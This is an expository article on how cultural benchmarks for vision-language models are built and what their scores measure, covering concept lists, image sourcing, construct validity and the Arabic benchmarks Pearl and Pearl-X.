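# Culture-specific benchmarks for multimodal models: image questions built from lists of cultural concepts

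## Cultural image benchmarks and what their scores are meant to show

A vision-language model (VLM), such as a chatbot that can answer questions about a photograph, is a machine-learning system that takes images and text as input and responds in text. *Multilingual Vision-Language Models, A Survey* (Manea and Libovický, 2025) describes the usual design, in which developers take a language model already trained on large amounts of text, add a component that converts pictures into a form the language model can process, and train the connection between the two. When a VLM answers a question about a picture, it can therefore draw on a good deal that it learned from text alone, including much about countries and the people who live in them.

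A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a rule for marking the answers. Researchers run it on many models and compare the scores. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, treat it as a task and a metric that together represent a phenomenon. In the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, for example, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to solve grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the answer matches the key exactly. In a cultural image benchmark, the phenomenon is usually called something like "cultural understanding", the task is to answer questions about pictures of garments, dishes, instruments or buildings, and the metric is most often the percentage of correct answers. Researchers disagree about how far that percentage measures cultural understanding rather than something easier.

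### Why researchers began to build them

Much of computer vision developed using ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs first released in 2009. In *No Classification without Representation*, Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017) tried to find out where the images in ImageNet and another collection, Open Images, came from. They could identify the country for part of ImageNet and for roughly 2 million of the 9 million images in Open Images. About 45% of the located ImageNet images came from the United States, compared with 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Of the located images in Open Images, more than 32% came from the United States, and six countries in North America and Europe together supplied 60%. The researchers acknowledged that the located images may not be typical of the rest, but the skew is very large.

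The same researchers asked people in Hyderabad, India, to find web pictures of bridegrooms from communities they identified with. A classifier trained on ImageNet was likely to label these pictures "chain mail", a kind of armour. Although the label names something worn, the face influenced it most in every picture the researchers checked.

ImageNet's list of categories is biased because it comes from WordNet, a database of English words. *Visually Grounded Reasoning across Languages and Cultures* (Liu, Bugliarello and colleagues, 2021) traces the bias through every stage of ImageNet's construction. The widely used subset of 1,000 categories began as a random draw from the larger list, and it includes 147 kinds of dog. ImageNet's builders searched for pictures mainly in English. Crowd workers then cleaned up the results, and the builders discarded annotations on which the workers disagreed,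 although people in different places would be expected to disagree if they picture a thing differently.

Adding photographs from more countries does not supply the concepts missing from such a list. If the list has no entry for jallikattu, the Tamil bull-taming sport, the benchmark will have no question about it, however many pictures come from Tamil Nadu. Liu and colleagues had native speakers choose both the concepts and the pictures for their test set, MaRVL, which became an early template for building benchmarks from lists.

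### One item, from concept to score

An item is one test question with its image or images, its answer options if it has any, and its correct answer. An invented example is an item about the agal, the doubled black cord that holds a man's headscarf in place. Alwajih, Magdy and colleagues (2025) note in *Pearl* that men wear it in Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and other Gulf states, with regional differences in shape, colour and style. They used the agal in Pearl-X, a set of questions about things that several Arab countries share.

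Before anyone writes a question, the benchmark's builders fix a concept list of culturally specific things. One entry, under clothing, is the agal, a cord worn over a headscarf. It is a shared concept because it exists in several countries in different local forms. The builders then look for pictures and record the country each one comes from. Suppose they find a photograph, taken from behind, of a man on a waterfront with glass towers across the water. He wears a white headscarf and a black agal with two long tails that hang down his back, and the builders' notes describe the tails as typical of Qatar.

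Someone then writes the question, "Which country is this style of head cord typical of?" The correct answer is Qatar, and the wrong options, or distractors, are Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Iraq. If the distractors were Norway, Peru and Japan, a model could pick Qatar without telling a tailed cord from a plain one, so an item's difficulty depends heavily on its distractors. For this reason, Park, Baek and colleagues (2024), who built the Korean culture benchmark in *Evaluating Visual and Cultural Interpretation* with the help of a VLM, instructed that model to keep all four options highly similar.

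On multiple-choice questions, the model replies with a letter, and a program marks it 1 if it matches the key and 0 otherwise. The score is the fraction of items marked 1. With four options, the chance level (the score expected from random guessing) is 25%. When a model answers in its own words, benchmark builders often use a language model to judge whether the reply means the same as the key. Either way, the mark is a single digit that doesn't show how the model reached its answer.

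### Four abilities behind one correct answer

A model could arrive at "Qatar" in quite different ways, and four abilities may be involved:

- **Seeing** the object: the model picks out the cord and its two tails.
- **Naming** it: the model connects what it has picked out with the word "agal".
- **Knowing** facts about it: the model has learned that the tailed style is typical of Qatar.
- **Guessing** from a generalisation about a country: the glass towers suggest a rich Gulf state, rich Gulf state suggests Qatar, and the cord plays no part.

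The towers here are a cue, meaning anything in the image or question, other than the object being asked about, that hints at a country or culture. Answering an item may not require every ability. For example, a model might link the tailed cord directly to Qatar without using the word "agal".

Wrong answers can show more clearly than right ones whether a model recognizes an object and whether it knows the object's cultural meaning. *Benchmarking Vision Language Models for Cultural Understanding* (Awal, Nayak and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples from GPT-4. One question showed a string of coral beads and asked what the object is a sign of in Nigerian culture. The annotator's answer was royalty, but GPT-4 answered "Coral Beads", which correctly names the object but doesn't give its meaning. Another question asked which type of glass Turkish people use for the drink in the picture. The annotator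 answered "slim-waisted glass" and GPT-4 answered "tulip glass", which Awal and colleagues count as a confusion with a beer glass. This case is less clear because English speakers often call the Turkish tea glass tulip-shaped, so the mark may depend on which name the annotator had in mind.

Some builders write separate questions for separate abilities. Park and colleagues give each picture one question about recognising what it shows, and at least one more that requires knowledge about it. Outside the cultural field, *Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (2026) divides knowledge questions about images into recognising the entity and recalling the fact. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (2026) turns much the same division into a procedure. For the agal, a tester would first check that the model can identify the object in the picture, then ask the original question. If the answer is wrong, the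 tester would ask again with the name written in: "Which country is the agal with two tails typical of?" A correct answer now means that the model had the fact but could not retrieve it from the picture. If the model fails again, the procedure classes the fact as unknown to it. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) filters more strictly, dropping every picture whose main subject the model misidentifies, so that failures of recognition are not counted as missing knowledge.

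Guessing needs a separate check. *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?* (2025) replaces the picture with an uninformative one, such as random pixels, and keeps the question the same. If the model still answers correctly, the wording alone was enough, and the item is removed. But this check would miss guesses based on the glass towers in the background. Replacing the picture removes the towers along with the cord, so a model that had relied on them would fail and the item would look sound. Catching that kind of guess requires keeping the cord and changing the background.

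### Construct validity and proxies

Cultural understanding is a construct, which means researchers can't measure it directly and have to infer it from things they can count. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) makes this point about the capabilities of language models in general. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the ability it is named after. If models could answer most items in a benchmark of Gulf culture by recognizing skylines, a model might score 95% and know little about Gulf culture beyond its architecture. The score would correctly count the model's right answers but have low construct validity.

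A score can also understate a model's ability. Bean and colleagues warn of unmeasured subtasks, which a model must complete to get the mark but which aren't part of the ability being tested. For example, a model that correctly identifies the cord as Qatari loses the point if it answers in a full sentence and the marking program accepts only a letter. Bean and colleagues recommend testing the subtask separately. In their review of 445 language-model benchmarks, only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity.

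Correlations are one form of such evidence. Scores on a test should correlate more closely with scores on other tests of the same ability (convergent validity) than with scores on tests of different abilities (discriminant validity). If models that do well on Gulf clothing also do well on Gulf food, but do equally well on geometry, the clothing items may be measuring general ability, and the scores don't show that the benchmark measures knowledge specific to Gulf culture.

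These benchmarks use a proxy, a measurable stand-in for culture, to connect the construct to the items. Awal and colleagues state that they use country as a proxy for a cultural group and that national borders can hide minority and diaspora communities. For example, a photograph labelled "Iraq" might show an Arab man in an agal or a Kurdish man in a turban, and the label would be correct for both. Manea and Libovický, drawing on an earlier review of 90 articles, distinguish demographic proxies such as region, language or religion from semantic ones such as food, drink or values. The agal item depends on both kinds, since the concept list stands in for what people in the Gulf share and the country label stands in for who they are.

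A list of objects also favours questions about naming those objects. Yadav, Tilton and colleagues (2025), in *Cultural Evaluations of Vision-Language Models*, argue that existing datasets often reduce culture to naming things. They refer to the critic Roland Barthes's distinction between what an image literally shows and what viewers associate with it. A model could match every agal to its country and still fail questions about when a man would wear one or what other people would take it to mean.

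### Regional associations and stereotypes

If the tailed cord really is typical of Qatar, a model that has learned this has learned something true, and a benchmark of regional dress could hardly do without such associations. They become a problem when the model relies on them instead of the image. Suppose a photograph shows a man in a baseball cap, the question is "What is this man from Qatar wearing on his head?", and the model replies "an agal". This answer is stereotype-consistent, meaning that it follows from a generalisation about a country and not from what the image shows. Such answers can also be correct. A model that chose Qatar because of the towers gave a stereotype-consistent answer that was marked correct.

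Davani, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Framework to Operationalize Social Stereotypes for Responsible AI Evaluations*, call the distinction between a stereotype and a fact "often blurry". Hindus often pray in temples, they write, but treating all Hindus as temple-goers can be stereotyping, since Hindu practice includes much else. They also want evaluators to record who holds a belief, where, and in what period. Place and period matter for clothes as much as for beliefs, since a style of cord can spread to a neighbouring country or go out of fashion.

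*OASIS Uncovers* (2025), a study of image generators, defines stereotypes numerically. For example, a set of generated pictures of American doctors contains the stereotype "male" if the share of men in it is higher than among real American doctors. In symbols, P(male | generated doctors) > P*(male | doctors), where P* is the true distribution. This definition works for a set of pictures but is too coarse for judging answers about individual pictures.

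Suppose a benchmark asks which cord a man is wearing in each of 100 photographs of men in Qatar, of whom 90 wear the tailed cord and 10 a plain one. A model that ignores the pictures and always answers "tailed" scores 90%, and is wrong about all ten men in plain cords. This counts as a stereotype under the definition, because the model answers "tailed" for 100% of the photographs when the true share is 90%. Another model also ignores the pictures, but answers "tailed" for 90 photographs picked at random and "plain" for the rest. On average it gets 82 right, 81 of the tailed cords and 1 of the plain ones, yet it shows no stereotype under the definition because its answers match the true share. For an image benchmark, a more informative test is whether the answer changes when the cord in the picture changes.

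### Kinds of evidence

An overall percentage doesn't show whether a model recognised what was in the picture, could name it, knew about it or guessed, so researchers also use other evidence. Awal and colleagues, for instance, ran a text-only test, giving a language model their questions without the pictures. In further runs they added the name of the country, or the names of objects that the image-search tool Google Lens had found in the picture. If a model can answer an item from the question alone, the item does not need its image. If adding the country's name is enough, the model may be using knowledge or a generalisation about that country, and this test cannot distinguish between the two. Other kinds of evidence also have limits, and they measure different things.

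| Evidence | What researchers examine | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Construction records | Who chose the concepts, found the pictures and checked the items | Does the content fit the benchmark's name? |
| Score comparisons | Scores by region, model and type of question | Where do models do worse, and by how much? |
| Parallel-language tests | The same items in English, a standard language and a dialect | Does the score depend on the language of the question? |
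| Ablations | Runs without the image, the question or part of the knowledge | Which parts of the input does a correct answer need? |
| Misleading cues | Items in which the background or wording points to the wrong country | Does the answer follow the object or the cue? |
| Criticism from cultural theory | The idea of culture behind the concept list and the questions | What does the benchmark leave out? |

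## How builders choose concepts and find images for them

Benchmark builders usually publish an account of how they made the benchmark, often with the instructions they gave to their annotators (the people who choose concepts, find pictures or write questions). These accounts show who decided what counts as cultural, which candidates the builders rejected, and who checked the rest. Some builders have native speakers list concepts under categories that apply to every culture, some have local teams brainstorm concepts up to a quota, and some use a program to extract concepts from Wikipedia. Others make no list and let contributors start from pictures.

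### Native speakers fill in shared categories

For MaRVL, Liu and colleagues took their categories from the Intercontinental Dictionary Series, a database of vocabulary from languages around the world that linguists have arranged in 22 thematic chapters. They kept 18 categories of concrete objects and events, including birds, drinks, clothing, sports, celebrations and musical instruments. All five languages in the benchmark (Indonesian, Mandarin Chinese, Swahili, Tamil and Turkish) share these categories, and speakers of each language decide what goes into them. The procedure for each language had four steps:

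1. Five native speakers each named five to ten concepts per category, normally by giving a link to a Wikipedia page. The concepts had to be common or representative among speakers of the language and, ideally, physical.
2. The researchers counted how many of the five speakers had named each concept. They kept a concept if at least two speakers had named it and it was among the five most-named in its category, with extra places for ties.
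3. Two native speakers looked for 12 pictures of each remaining concept.
4. The researchers dropped every concept with fewer than eight usable pictures.

If seven musical instruments get 5, 4, 3, 2, 2, 2 and 1 votes, the rule keeps six because of the tie for fifth place and drops the one that only one speaker named. With 18 categories and about five places in each, the rule should give roughly 90 concepts per language, and the actual lists had between 86 and 96.

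Counting votes keeps one person's odd choices off the list, but it also tends to exclude concepts that only a minority knows. If everyone who knew a concept named it, a concept familiar to 60% of speakers would get at least two votes out of five about 91% of the time. One familiar to 20% of speakers, such as a dish from one region or a festival of a small religious community, would do so only about 26% of the time, and would then have to compete for a place in the top five. Liu and colleagues report that 72.4% of the selected concepts had votes from at least three speakers, and take this as a sign that the concepts are representative. But the researchers had already removed every concept with a single vote, which raises that percentage.

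Liu and colleagues also repeatedly told the speakers to choose common or popular things, to avoid unusual concepts from heritage, tradition and folklore. MaRVL therefore leans towards everyday life more than many later benchmarks do. The preference for physical things leaves out much that has no fixed appearance, such as forms of address or the order in which guests eat. Some concepts have no Wikipedia page, especially in languages with fewer speakers online. The speakers could write down a name instead, but Liu and colleagues still list the dependence on Wikipedia among their limitations.

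Some concepts that speakers had agreed on were dropped because the web had too few suitable photographs of them. This last step removed 25 of the 454 concepts. Of those 25, 11 were Turkish, 10 were Swahili and none were Chinese.

Liu and colleagues recruited native speakers through two online platforms, Prolific and Proz. Almost all the Proz workers lived in countries where people speak the five languages, but most of the Prolific workers lived in North America and Western Europe. Workers from both platforms chose concepts, so emigrants may have cast some of the votes on what is common in Turkey or Tamil Nadu.

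MaRVL's method brought in concepts that an English-based list would have missed. About 21% of the benchmark's concepts, including the dosa and the siheyuan (a Chinese courtyard house), have no entry in the English WordNet, the source of ImageNet's categories. The share was highest for Tamil, at 30%, and lowest for Swahili, at 8%.

Park and colleagues adapted the method for K-Viscuit, their benchmark of Korean culture. They used the same dictionary to choose ten categories: food, beverages, games, celebrations, religion, tools, clothes, heritage, architecture and agriculture. They included heritage although MaRVL's instructions had discouraged it. Korean annotators collected the images, and this search also filtered the concepts, because they rejected abstract or symbolic images such as firework emojis for "celebration".

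GPT-4-Turbo then drafted most of the questions, and native speakers reviewed them. The reviewers rejected many factually correct drafts because they missed the cultural point the builders had in mind. They also removed questions that were meant to test cultural knowledge but only required recognising an object. The finished benchmark has 657 questions about 237 pictures. This kind of review catches mistakes that a fact-checker would miss, but the reviewers' own idea of Korean culture has a good deal of influence over which questions are kept.

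### Local teams brainstorm to a quota

*MMA-ASIA* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark built by research teams in China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Mongolia, Singapore, South Korea and Vietnam. Team members were native speakers who had lived in their country for more than ten years. The teams covered nine themes: daily life, food, transport, buildings, history, geography and climate, education, clothing, and language and race. For each theme, a team had to produce at least 56 keywords or short phrases, which it then used to search the web for texts and pictures.

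The quota of 56 keywords per theme probably follows from the planned size of the benchmark, since nine themes make 504 keywords and each country has 500 questions in each format. A team that ran out of ideas for one theme made up the number with keywords from another, so the quota secures the number of questions better than the balance between themes. For example, a team with only 40 keywords about transport might add 16 about food.

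A quota of this size leaves room for less famous things, unlike MaRVL's limit of about five concepts per category. But the fifty-sixth keyword counts as much as the first, even if few people in the country would have thought of it. MMA-ASIA's procedure also has no equivalent of MaRVL's vote count, so a reader can't tell how many people would agree that a keyword is typical.

Themes such as history and education include concepts that are hard to photograph. Zheng and colleagues put questions that didn't suit a picture into a separate text-only part, so the image questions cover less intangible culture than the benchmark as a whole. Large countries are also hard to cover. The Indian questions are in Hindi and English, but India has 22 official languages, and a team that writes in Hindi may overlook concepts that people mainly discuss in Bengali or Tamil.

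The teams compared several sources whenever a text or picture was ambiguous, to catch errors. For every question, they also wrote down "knowledge points", the minimum facts needed to reach the answer. Linguists in each country then reviewed the wording, translations, answer options and knowledge points. Writing the facts down separately lets a reviewer check them without guessing the author's reasoning.

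Brainstorming doesn't have to rely on people alone, and the builders of Pearl-X drafted their list of shared Arab concepts with a model's help.

### Programs extract concepts from Wikipedia

CultureVerse is far larger than any of these benchmarks, with 19,682 concepts from 188 countries or regions, an average of about 105 each. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *CultureVLM*, built it to test VLMs and to train their own, also called CultureVLM. They first fixed 15 categories of tangible culture, such as food, festivals, landmarks and performing arts. They decided against starting from a few topics and following links between Wikipedia pages, because that tends to produce broad subjects like "Mediterranean cuisine", which no single picture can show.

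GPT-4o extracted names that fitted the categories from the Wikipedia documents. The builders then merged duplicates, kept only names that appeared at least twice in the documents about a country, and finally used GPT-4o again to remove names that were too abstract or too general. It removed "Imperial Cuisine" as too abstract and "Steak" as lacking a distinct region.

What counts as cultural therefore depends on which categories the builders choose, what Wikipedia's editors write about, and what GPT-4o judges to be specific enough. The rule of two mentions measures how often people have written about something, which may differ a lot from how often anyone eats, wears or uses it. Recent fashions and the customs of small communities are likely to fall below the threshold. The filter for general things can also remove concepts that are important to a culture but not unique to it, such as steak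 in Argentina.

Annotators checked the test set, which has 11,085 concepts and 31,382 questions, for whether each concept represents its country, whether the picture shows it properly, and whether the question has exactly one right answer. Liu, Jin and colleagues report that more than 98% of the automatically produced items were correct, which would leave up to about 600 for the annotators to repair or remove. The test set uses the more common concepts and the first picture that Google Images returned for each. The training set is probably less accurate, because it includes the rarer concepts, uses the next four pictures, and had no human check of this kind.

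A newer dataset shows that better models don't solve the problem of thin documentation. Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models*, assembled CulturalBind from two existing collections, one based on Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia, and one validated by native speakers. They left out unique landmarks because they wanted kinds of things with many examples, such as the nadaswaram, a South Indian wind instrument. Food and drink make up nearly 40% of the 1,090 concepts. Asian regions account for 649 concepts and African regions for only 65, which Nikandrou and colleagues connect with gaps in Wikidata and Wikipedia.

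Other builders start with a source that someone else compiled for a different purpose, so their benchmarks have the same gaps as the source. GIMMICK starts with the UNESCO heritage list, and CulturalVQA starts with CANDLE, a corpus of cultural statements.

### Contributors start from pictures

Romero, Lyu and colleagues (2024) gave contributors to *CVQA* ten broad categories rather than a list of concepts. They asked for pictures relevant to the contributors' own cultures, with one to three questions about each. They took most of the categories from an earlier question set that wasn't specific to culture, and added one for public figures and pop culture. *CVQA* has 10,374 questions about 5,239 pictures, covering 30 countries and 31 languages. Each combination of country and language has at least 200 questions, but the builders didn't require a balance between categories.

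This approach is good at finding recent and informal things. An example in the annotation guidelines is a Javanese question about the *polisi cepek*, a man who unofficially directs traffic at a junction. He would be unlikely to appear on a heritage list. Categories for brands, vehicles and pop culture also cover things that people use every day but might not describe as part of their culture.

The weakness of CVQA's approach is that, without a list of concepts to check the pictures against, nobody can tell what is missing. If a list has 90 concepts and pictures exist for only 80, the gap is visible. CVQA's contents depend on what its contributors knew, had photographed or could find. Romero and colleagues found these people through their own contacts in language communities and language-technology research. Of the 76 annotators, 36 answered a questionnaire about themselves. About 89% of those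 36 had lived in the country for more than 16 years, and many were between 18 and 30, so the benchmark may have better coverage of the food students eat than of the food their grandparents cook.

A second annotator from the same country and language reviewed every question. The common mistakes were spelling and grammar, questions with no cultural content, pictures from unsuitable sources, and questions that people could answer without the picture. In an Ecuadorian example from the guidelines, "In which month is this celebration held?" is acceptable, but naming the festival, Mama Negra, makes the picture unnecessary. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that comparing scores between countries may be unfair because contributors in some regions wrote mostly simple naming questions while others asked for deeper knowledge.

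| Benchmark | Who decides what is cultural | What is likely to be missing | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaRVL | Five native speakers per language, by vote | Things only a minority knows, things without a physical form | At least two votes and eight usable pictures |
| K-Viscuit | Korean annotators, within ten categories | Abstract and symbolic things | Native speakers review each drafted question |
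| MMA-ASIA | A team in each country | Things outside the team's experience | Linguists in the country review the questions |
| CultureVerse | The builders, Wikipedia's editors and GPT-4o | Recent or poorly documented things, things common to many countries | People check the test set |
| CVQA | Each contributor | Unknown, since there is no list to compare with | A second annotator from the same country and language |

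### Things of mixed origin

Every method has trouble with things that have spread from one culture to another or that mix several cultures. A Chinese dish that people in Singapore eat every week could count as Chinese, Singaporean or both. *Crowdsource, Crawl, or Generate?* (Cahyawijaya, Lovenia and colleagues, 2025) gives the most explicit rules for such cases. It describes SEA-VL, a collection of pictures from 11 Southeast Asian countries, whose reviewers rated each picture on a five-point scale. The top rating is for things unique to the region, such as pad thai, batik and the Petronas Towers. The middle rating is for things that came from elsewhere but are very common there, such as Chinese New Year in Singapore or rambutan-flavoured sweets. A picture of the Super Bowl gets the lowest rating.

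Cahyawijaya and colleagues' project accepted a picture if its average rating reached the middle of the scale, so pictures of things borrowed from other cultures could be included. They still describe their handling of colonial and global influences as simplistic and ad hoc, and recommend that social scientists write a systematic guideline. On a single scale from "unique to the region" to "unrelated", things of mixed origin rate as belonging less to the region, though a person in Singapore may consider Chinese New Year fully Singaporean.

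### Crowdsourcing, crawling and generation compared

SEA-VL's builders tried three ways of getting pictures: asking volunteers for their own photographs, filtering huge collections of web images, and having models generate pictures from text.

**Crowdsourcing** took 85 days and brought in about 10,000 photographs, of which the project accepted 8,018. At least two people reviewed each picture, and another joined if they disagreed too much. The builders put the relevance of these pictures at 89% or more. They report the time and effort spent but no price per picture. Contributors earned points towards co-authorship, and a photograph from Laos or Timor-Leste was worth twice as much as one from Indonesia or Singapore, so 50 pictures from Laos or 100 from Indonesia were enough to become a co-author. The collection was still uneven, with 3,242 accepted pictures from Indonesia and 12 from Timor-Leste.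 Singapore, with 6 million people, has almost three times as many as Vietnam, with 100 million.

**Crawling** took four days. The builders began with a set of reference pictures that other researchers had already identified as Southeast Asian. A program turned every picture into a list of numbers and calculated how similar each web image was to the references. It kept a web image *x* if its average similarity to the *n* reference pictures *z* reached a threshold *ρ*:

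(1/*n*) Σ sim(*x*, *z*) ≥ *ρ*

With *ρ* set at 0.545, the filter kept roughly one image in a thousand. The project started with about 1.28 billion web images and had about 1.27 million after removing duplicates. In the samples that people checked, about 85% of the images were relevant.

This filter favors images similar to those earlier researchers had already collected. The reference pictures came from the Southeast Asian part of CVQA and from SEA-VQA, an older question set about landmarks, traditions and art. Averaging the similarity scores strengthens this effect. For example, with 100 reference pictures, a web image of a village bus might score 0.9 against five of them and 0.5 against the other 95. Its average is 0.52, so the filter rejects it, but accepts an unremarkable temple scene that scores 0.55 against every reference.

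The 85% may also be somewhat high for the final collection, because the builders ran the filter at full scale on COYO and LAION, two general collections of web images. In the two bands of similarity that the builders kept, people had judged only 78% and 82% of the pictures from COYO relevant, compared with 90% and 94% of those from a Wikipedia-based source. The builders' table comparing SEA-VL with other datasets uses an estimate of 80%.

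**Generating images** did not work. The builders used four image generators to make pictures of people eating a named dish, visiting a heritage site or taking part in a tradition. Human judges scored how accurately each picture showed its subject, from 1 (irrelevant) to 3 (correct). No generator averaged 1.5 in any category. The best averages were 1.42 for food and 1.38 for traditions, while real photographs scored close to 3. Only one person judged each category, but the gap is too wide for one strict judge to explain. The generators date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may well do better. Even with better generators, a picture would still show what one model has learned to associate with a name. If that association is wrong, a benchmark built on the picture will penalise models that correctly recognise the real thing.

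The relevance figures for the three methods aren't directly comparable. Reviewers rated the volunteers' photographs on the five-option scale, the people who checked the crawled pictures answered "yes", "no" or "not sure", and the judges of generated pictures compared them with the text request. The difference between 89% and 85% could therefore come from how relevance was judged. The difference in speed is much clearer, and supports the builders' advice to use filtered web images for large training sets and volunteers' photographs for difficult test sets. A training set is still usable with some irrelevant pictures, but each one in a test set produces a faulty item.

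### Licences, leaks and hidden faces

Builders need permission to publish the pictures they collect. MaRVL, K-Viscuit, MMA-ASIA and CulturalBind use web images under Creative Commons licences, which let other people reuse a work on certain conditions. K-Viscuit's main source was Wikimedia Commons, the picture archive of Wikipedia's parent foundation. CVQA's contributors could take pictures from a list of approved sites, and those who submitted their own photographs chose whether to allow commercial use or only research. CultureVerse's pictures come from Google Images, and its builders state that they use them only for research. Google Images offers a far wider choice, but its pictures may be harder for others to republish.

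An open licence that lets a benchmark builder use a picture also lets the developer of a VLM train on it, so a model may have already seen the photograph next to a caption that names the object. Romero and colleagues recommended personal photographs for this reason, and PoVisLE used private photographs.

CVQA compared the two sources and found only small differences. LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model from 2023, answered 48.8% of the English questions correctly on contributors' photographs and 49.7% on web images, while another model did slightly better on the contributors' photographs. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of an image's source from that of its subject. Contributors most often had their own pictures of food, and food was among the harder categories for these models, so their photographs might have produced lower scores even if no model had seen any of the web images.

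Privacy rules change what the pictures show. CVQA and SEA-VL told contributors to hide private individuals' faces, number plates and house addresses, and CVQA also removed location data. Hiding faces makes no difference for most dishes and buildings, but it can obscure face paint, veils, jewellery and cosmetics such as thanaka, the pale paste that many people in Myanmar wear on their cheeks. It also removes a cue like the one that influenced the ImageNet classifier's labels for Indian bridegrooms.

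Written text is another cue that builders try to remove. CVQA's contributors had to blur any words that gave away the answer. For CulturalBind, Nikandrou and colleagues had GPT-5.2 discard every picture that showed the concept's name. It then compared the others with the concept's Wikipedia summary and kept the representative ones. The researchers checked the remaining pictures themselves and removed another 96. Choosing representative pictures makes the items fairer but also more uniform, because a picture of an unusual nadaswaram is less likely to match the summary.

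### Repeated objects and flattering views

If 30 pictures in a benchmark show the same garment, a model that recognises it gains 30 points for one piece of knowledge. Park and colleagues therefore allowed each object to appear at most twice in a category. MaRVL repeats concepts by design, requiring at least eight pictures for each. Its 5,670 examples cover 429 concepts, about 13 examples each, so it tests far fewer pieces of cultural knowledge than its size suggests.

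Automatic tools for removing duplicate images can make many mistakes. SEA-VL's builders chose a program that was fast enough for more than a million images, but when people checked 50 of the pairs it had marked as duplicates, they agreed with it only about 49% of the time. The builders then used it to cut their crawled collection from 1.72 million images to 1.27 million. Some of the removed images may have shown different things that look alike, such as two regional patterns of the same cloth, a distinction that a cultural benchmark should preserve.

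The available pictures also favour the attractive side of a culture. People take photographs at weddings and festivals, and tourists upload pictures of temples, but few people photograph everyday scenes such as a bus queue. The bias seems to depend on the source. CVQA's contributors often had to use web images for landmarks and public figures, while their own pictures covered food best. Cahyawijaya and colleagues warn that volunteers' photographs favour popular, present-day culture and places the volunteers can reach. They would like to send people to rural areas if they had the money.

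Rules against offensive content also make benchmarks show a more pleasant version of each country than the one its inhabitants know, though there are good reasons for such rules. SEA-VL's reviewers had to reject pictures that showed harmful stereotypes, and the guidelines give gang fights between Indonesian high-school students as an example. CVQA's contributors received a similar warning.

MaRVL's instructions partly counteract this. Annotators had to find pictures typical of what speakers of the language see, and they looked for scenes with several examples of the object, or with the object in use. The basketball pictures for the five languages therefore show different players and courts, whereas catalogue photographs of a ball would have looked the same in every language.

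### From procedure to understanding

Construction records can show whether a native speaker chose a concept, whether a second person checked the answer, and whether the builders had the right to publish the picture. They can also show that a benchmark covers less than its name suggests. CultureVerse, for example, covers 188 countries or regions, but only the tangible culture that Wikipedia describes.

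A careful procedure can still produce items that require little cultural understanding. When new annotators answered a sample of MaRVL's items, they agreed with the key between 93% and 98% of the time, depending on the language, which is strong evidence that the answers are correct. But for one Swahili item, a model must judge whether one picture shows several people wearing a *leso*, a kind of cloth, and the other shows a *leso* without people. A model can get this right by recognising the cloth and seeing whether anyone is wearing it, without knowing when or why people wear it. CVQA's guidelines also list "In what year is this photo taken?" as an acceptable question under tradition, art and history.

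Builders have to test people to find out whether their questions depend on familiarity with a culture. Park and colleagues gave 50 of their questions to 20 Koreans and 14 people from elsewhere. The Koreans averaged 80.2% and the others 47.0%, so knowing Korea clearly helped. The non-Koreans still scored well above chance (25%), which suggests that some questions could be answered by general knowledge or elimination. The Koreans got about one question in five wrong, partly because they knew some areas, such as history, less well than others. GPT-4-Turbo scored about as well as the Koreans, though it may not have used the same knowledge.

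## A worked case: the Arabic benchmarks Pearl and Pearl-X

Pearl is a set of Arabic questions about pictures of Arab heritage. Alwajih and colleagues took the pictures from Wikipedia, had a VLM draft the questions, and had native speakers check them. They also built Pearl-X, a much smaller set about shared concepts such as the agal. They published their instructions to the drafting models, so readers can follow the questions from the concept list to the score. Their May 2025 preprint and revised November 2025 paper give different sizes for Pearl but the same scores for Pearl-X.

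### How the team built Pearl

Alwajih and colleagues treat culture as heritage, meaning enduring traditions, values and practices rather than recent global ones. They chose ten domains: architecture, clothing, animals, plants, festivals, food, geography, handicrafts, landmarks and music. The pictures come from 19 countries, every Arab country except Comoros, Djibouti and Somalia.

The team collected articles and their pictures from Arabic Wikipedia. A program discarded pictures whose captions, articles and categories didn't fit together, and annotators removed irrelevant or inaccurate ones. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open VLM from the Chinese company Alibaba, then wrote a long caption for each picture, using the article and the original caption. It drafted questions and answers from the long caption alone, in Modern Standard Arabic (MSA), the formal written Arabic common to Arab countries. An error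 in the caption could therefore end up in both the question and its answer. Annotators checked the captions as well as the questions.

Qwen had instructions never to name the object in the question. One question about a Bahraini wind tower asks why architects in the Gulf invented "the tower shown in the picture". This rule is meant to make a model recognise the object before it can apply any knowledge about it. Some questions are multiple-choice or true/false, and the rest belong to 11 open-ended types such as cause and effect, comparison and role play. In one role-play question, the model has to act as a tour guide and explain Socotra's dragon's blood tree to visitors.

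Qwen produced about 309,000 question-answer pairs. Annotators revised about 16,000 of them, and after another round of checks the team kept 6,301 for the benchmark, of which 4,832 are closed (multiple-choice or true/false) and 1,469 are open. In the preprint, Alwajih and colleagues reported 6,867 questions and 45 annotators, compared with 37 annotators in the final paper. The number of annotators probably changed only because the team listed people differently, since eight preprint authors appear in the final paper's acknowledgements instead. The difference in questions matters more. UBC-NLP, the University of British Columbia's language-technology group, gives the preprint's figure of 6,867 on its download page for Pearl, so two researchers who both report "a Pearl score" may have used different tests.

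### From 100 candidates to 61 shared concepts

While working on Pearl, the team noticed that many things in the collection existed in several countries with small differences. They drew up about 100 candidates for a new test with help from o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. For this stage, their workflow diagram also shows a human beside "Deep Research", the name of an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes reports. The team removed irrelevant or inaccurate candidates and kept 61. Each had to occur in at least two Arab countries, and kabsa, a spiced rice dish, occurs in seven.

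The list that Alwajih and colleagues printed in the final paper has 58 entries, not 61. Four of them (citadels and forts, early mosques, old towns, and caravanserais) appear under both architecture and landmarks, which leaves 54 different entries. The keffiyeh, a headscarf, is listed both alone and with the agal, so counting it only once leaves 53.

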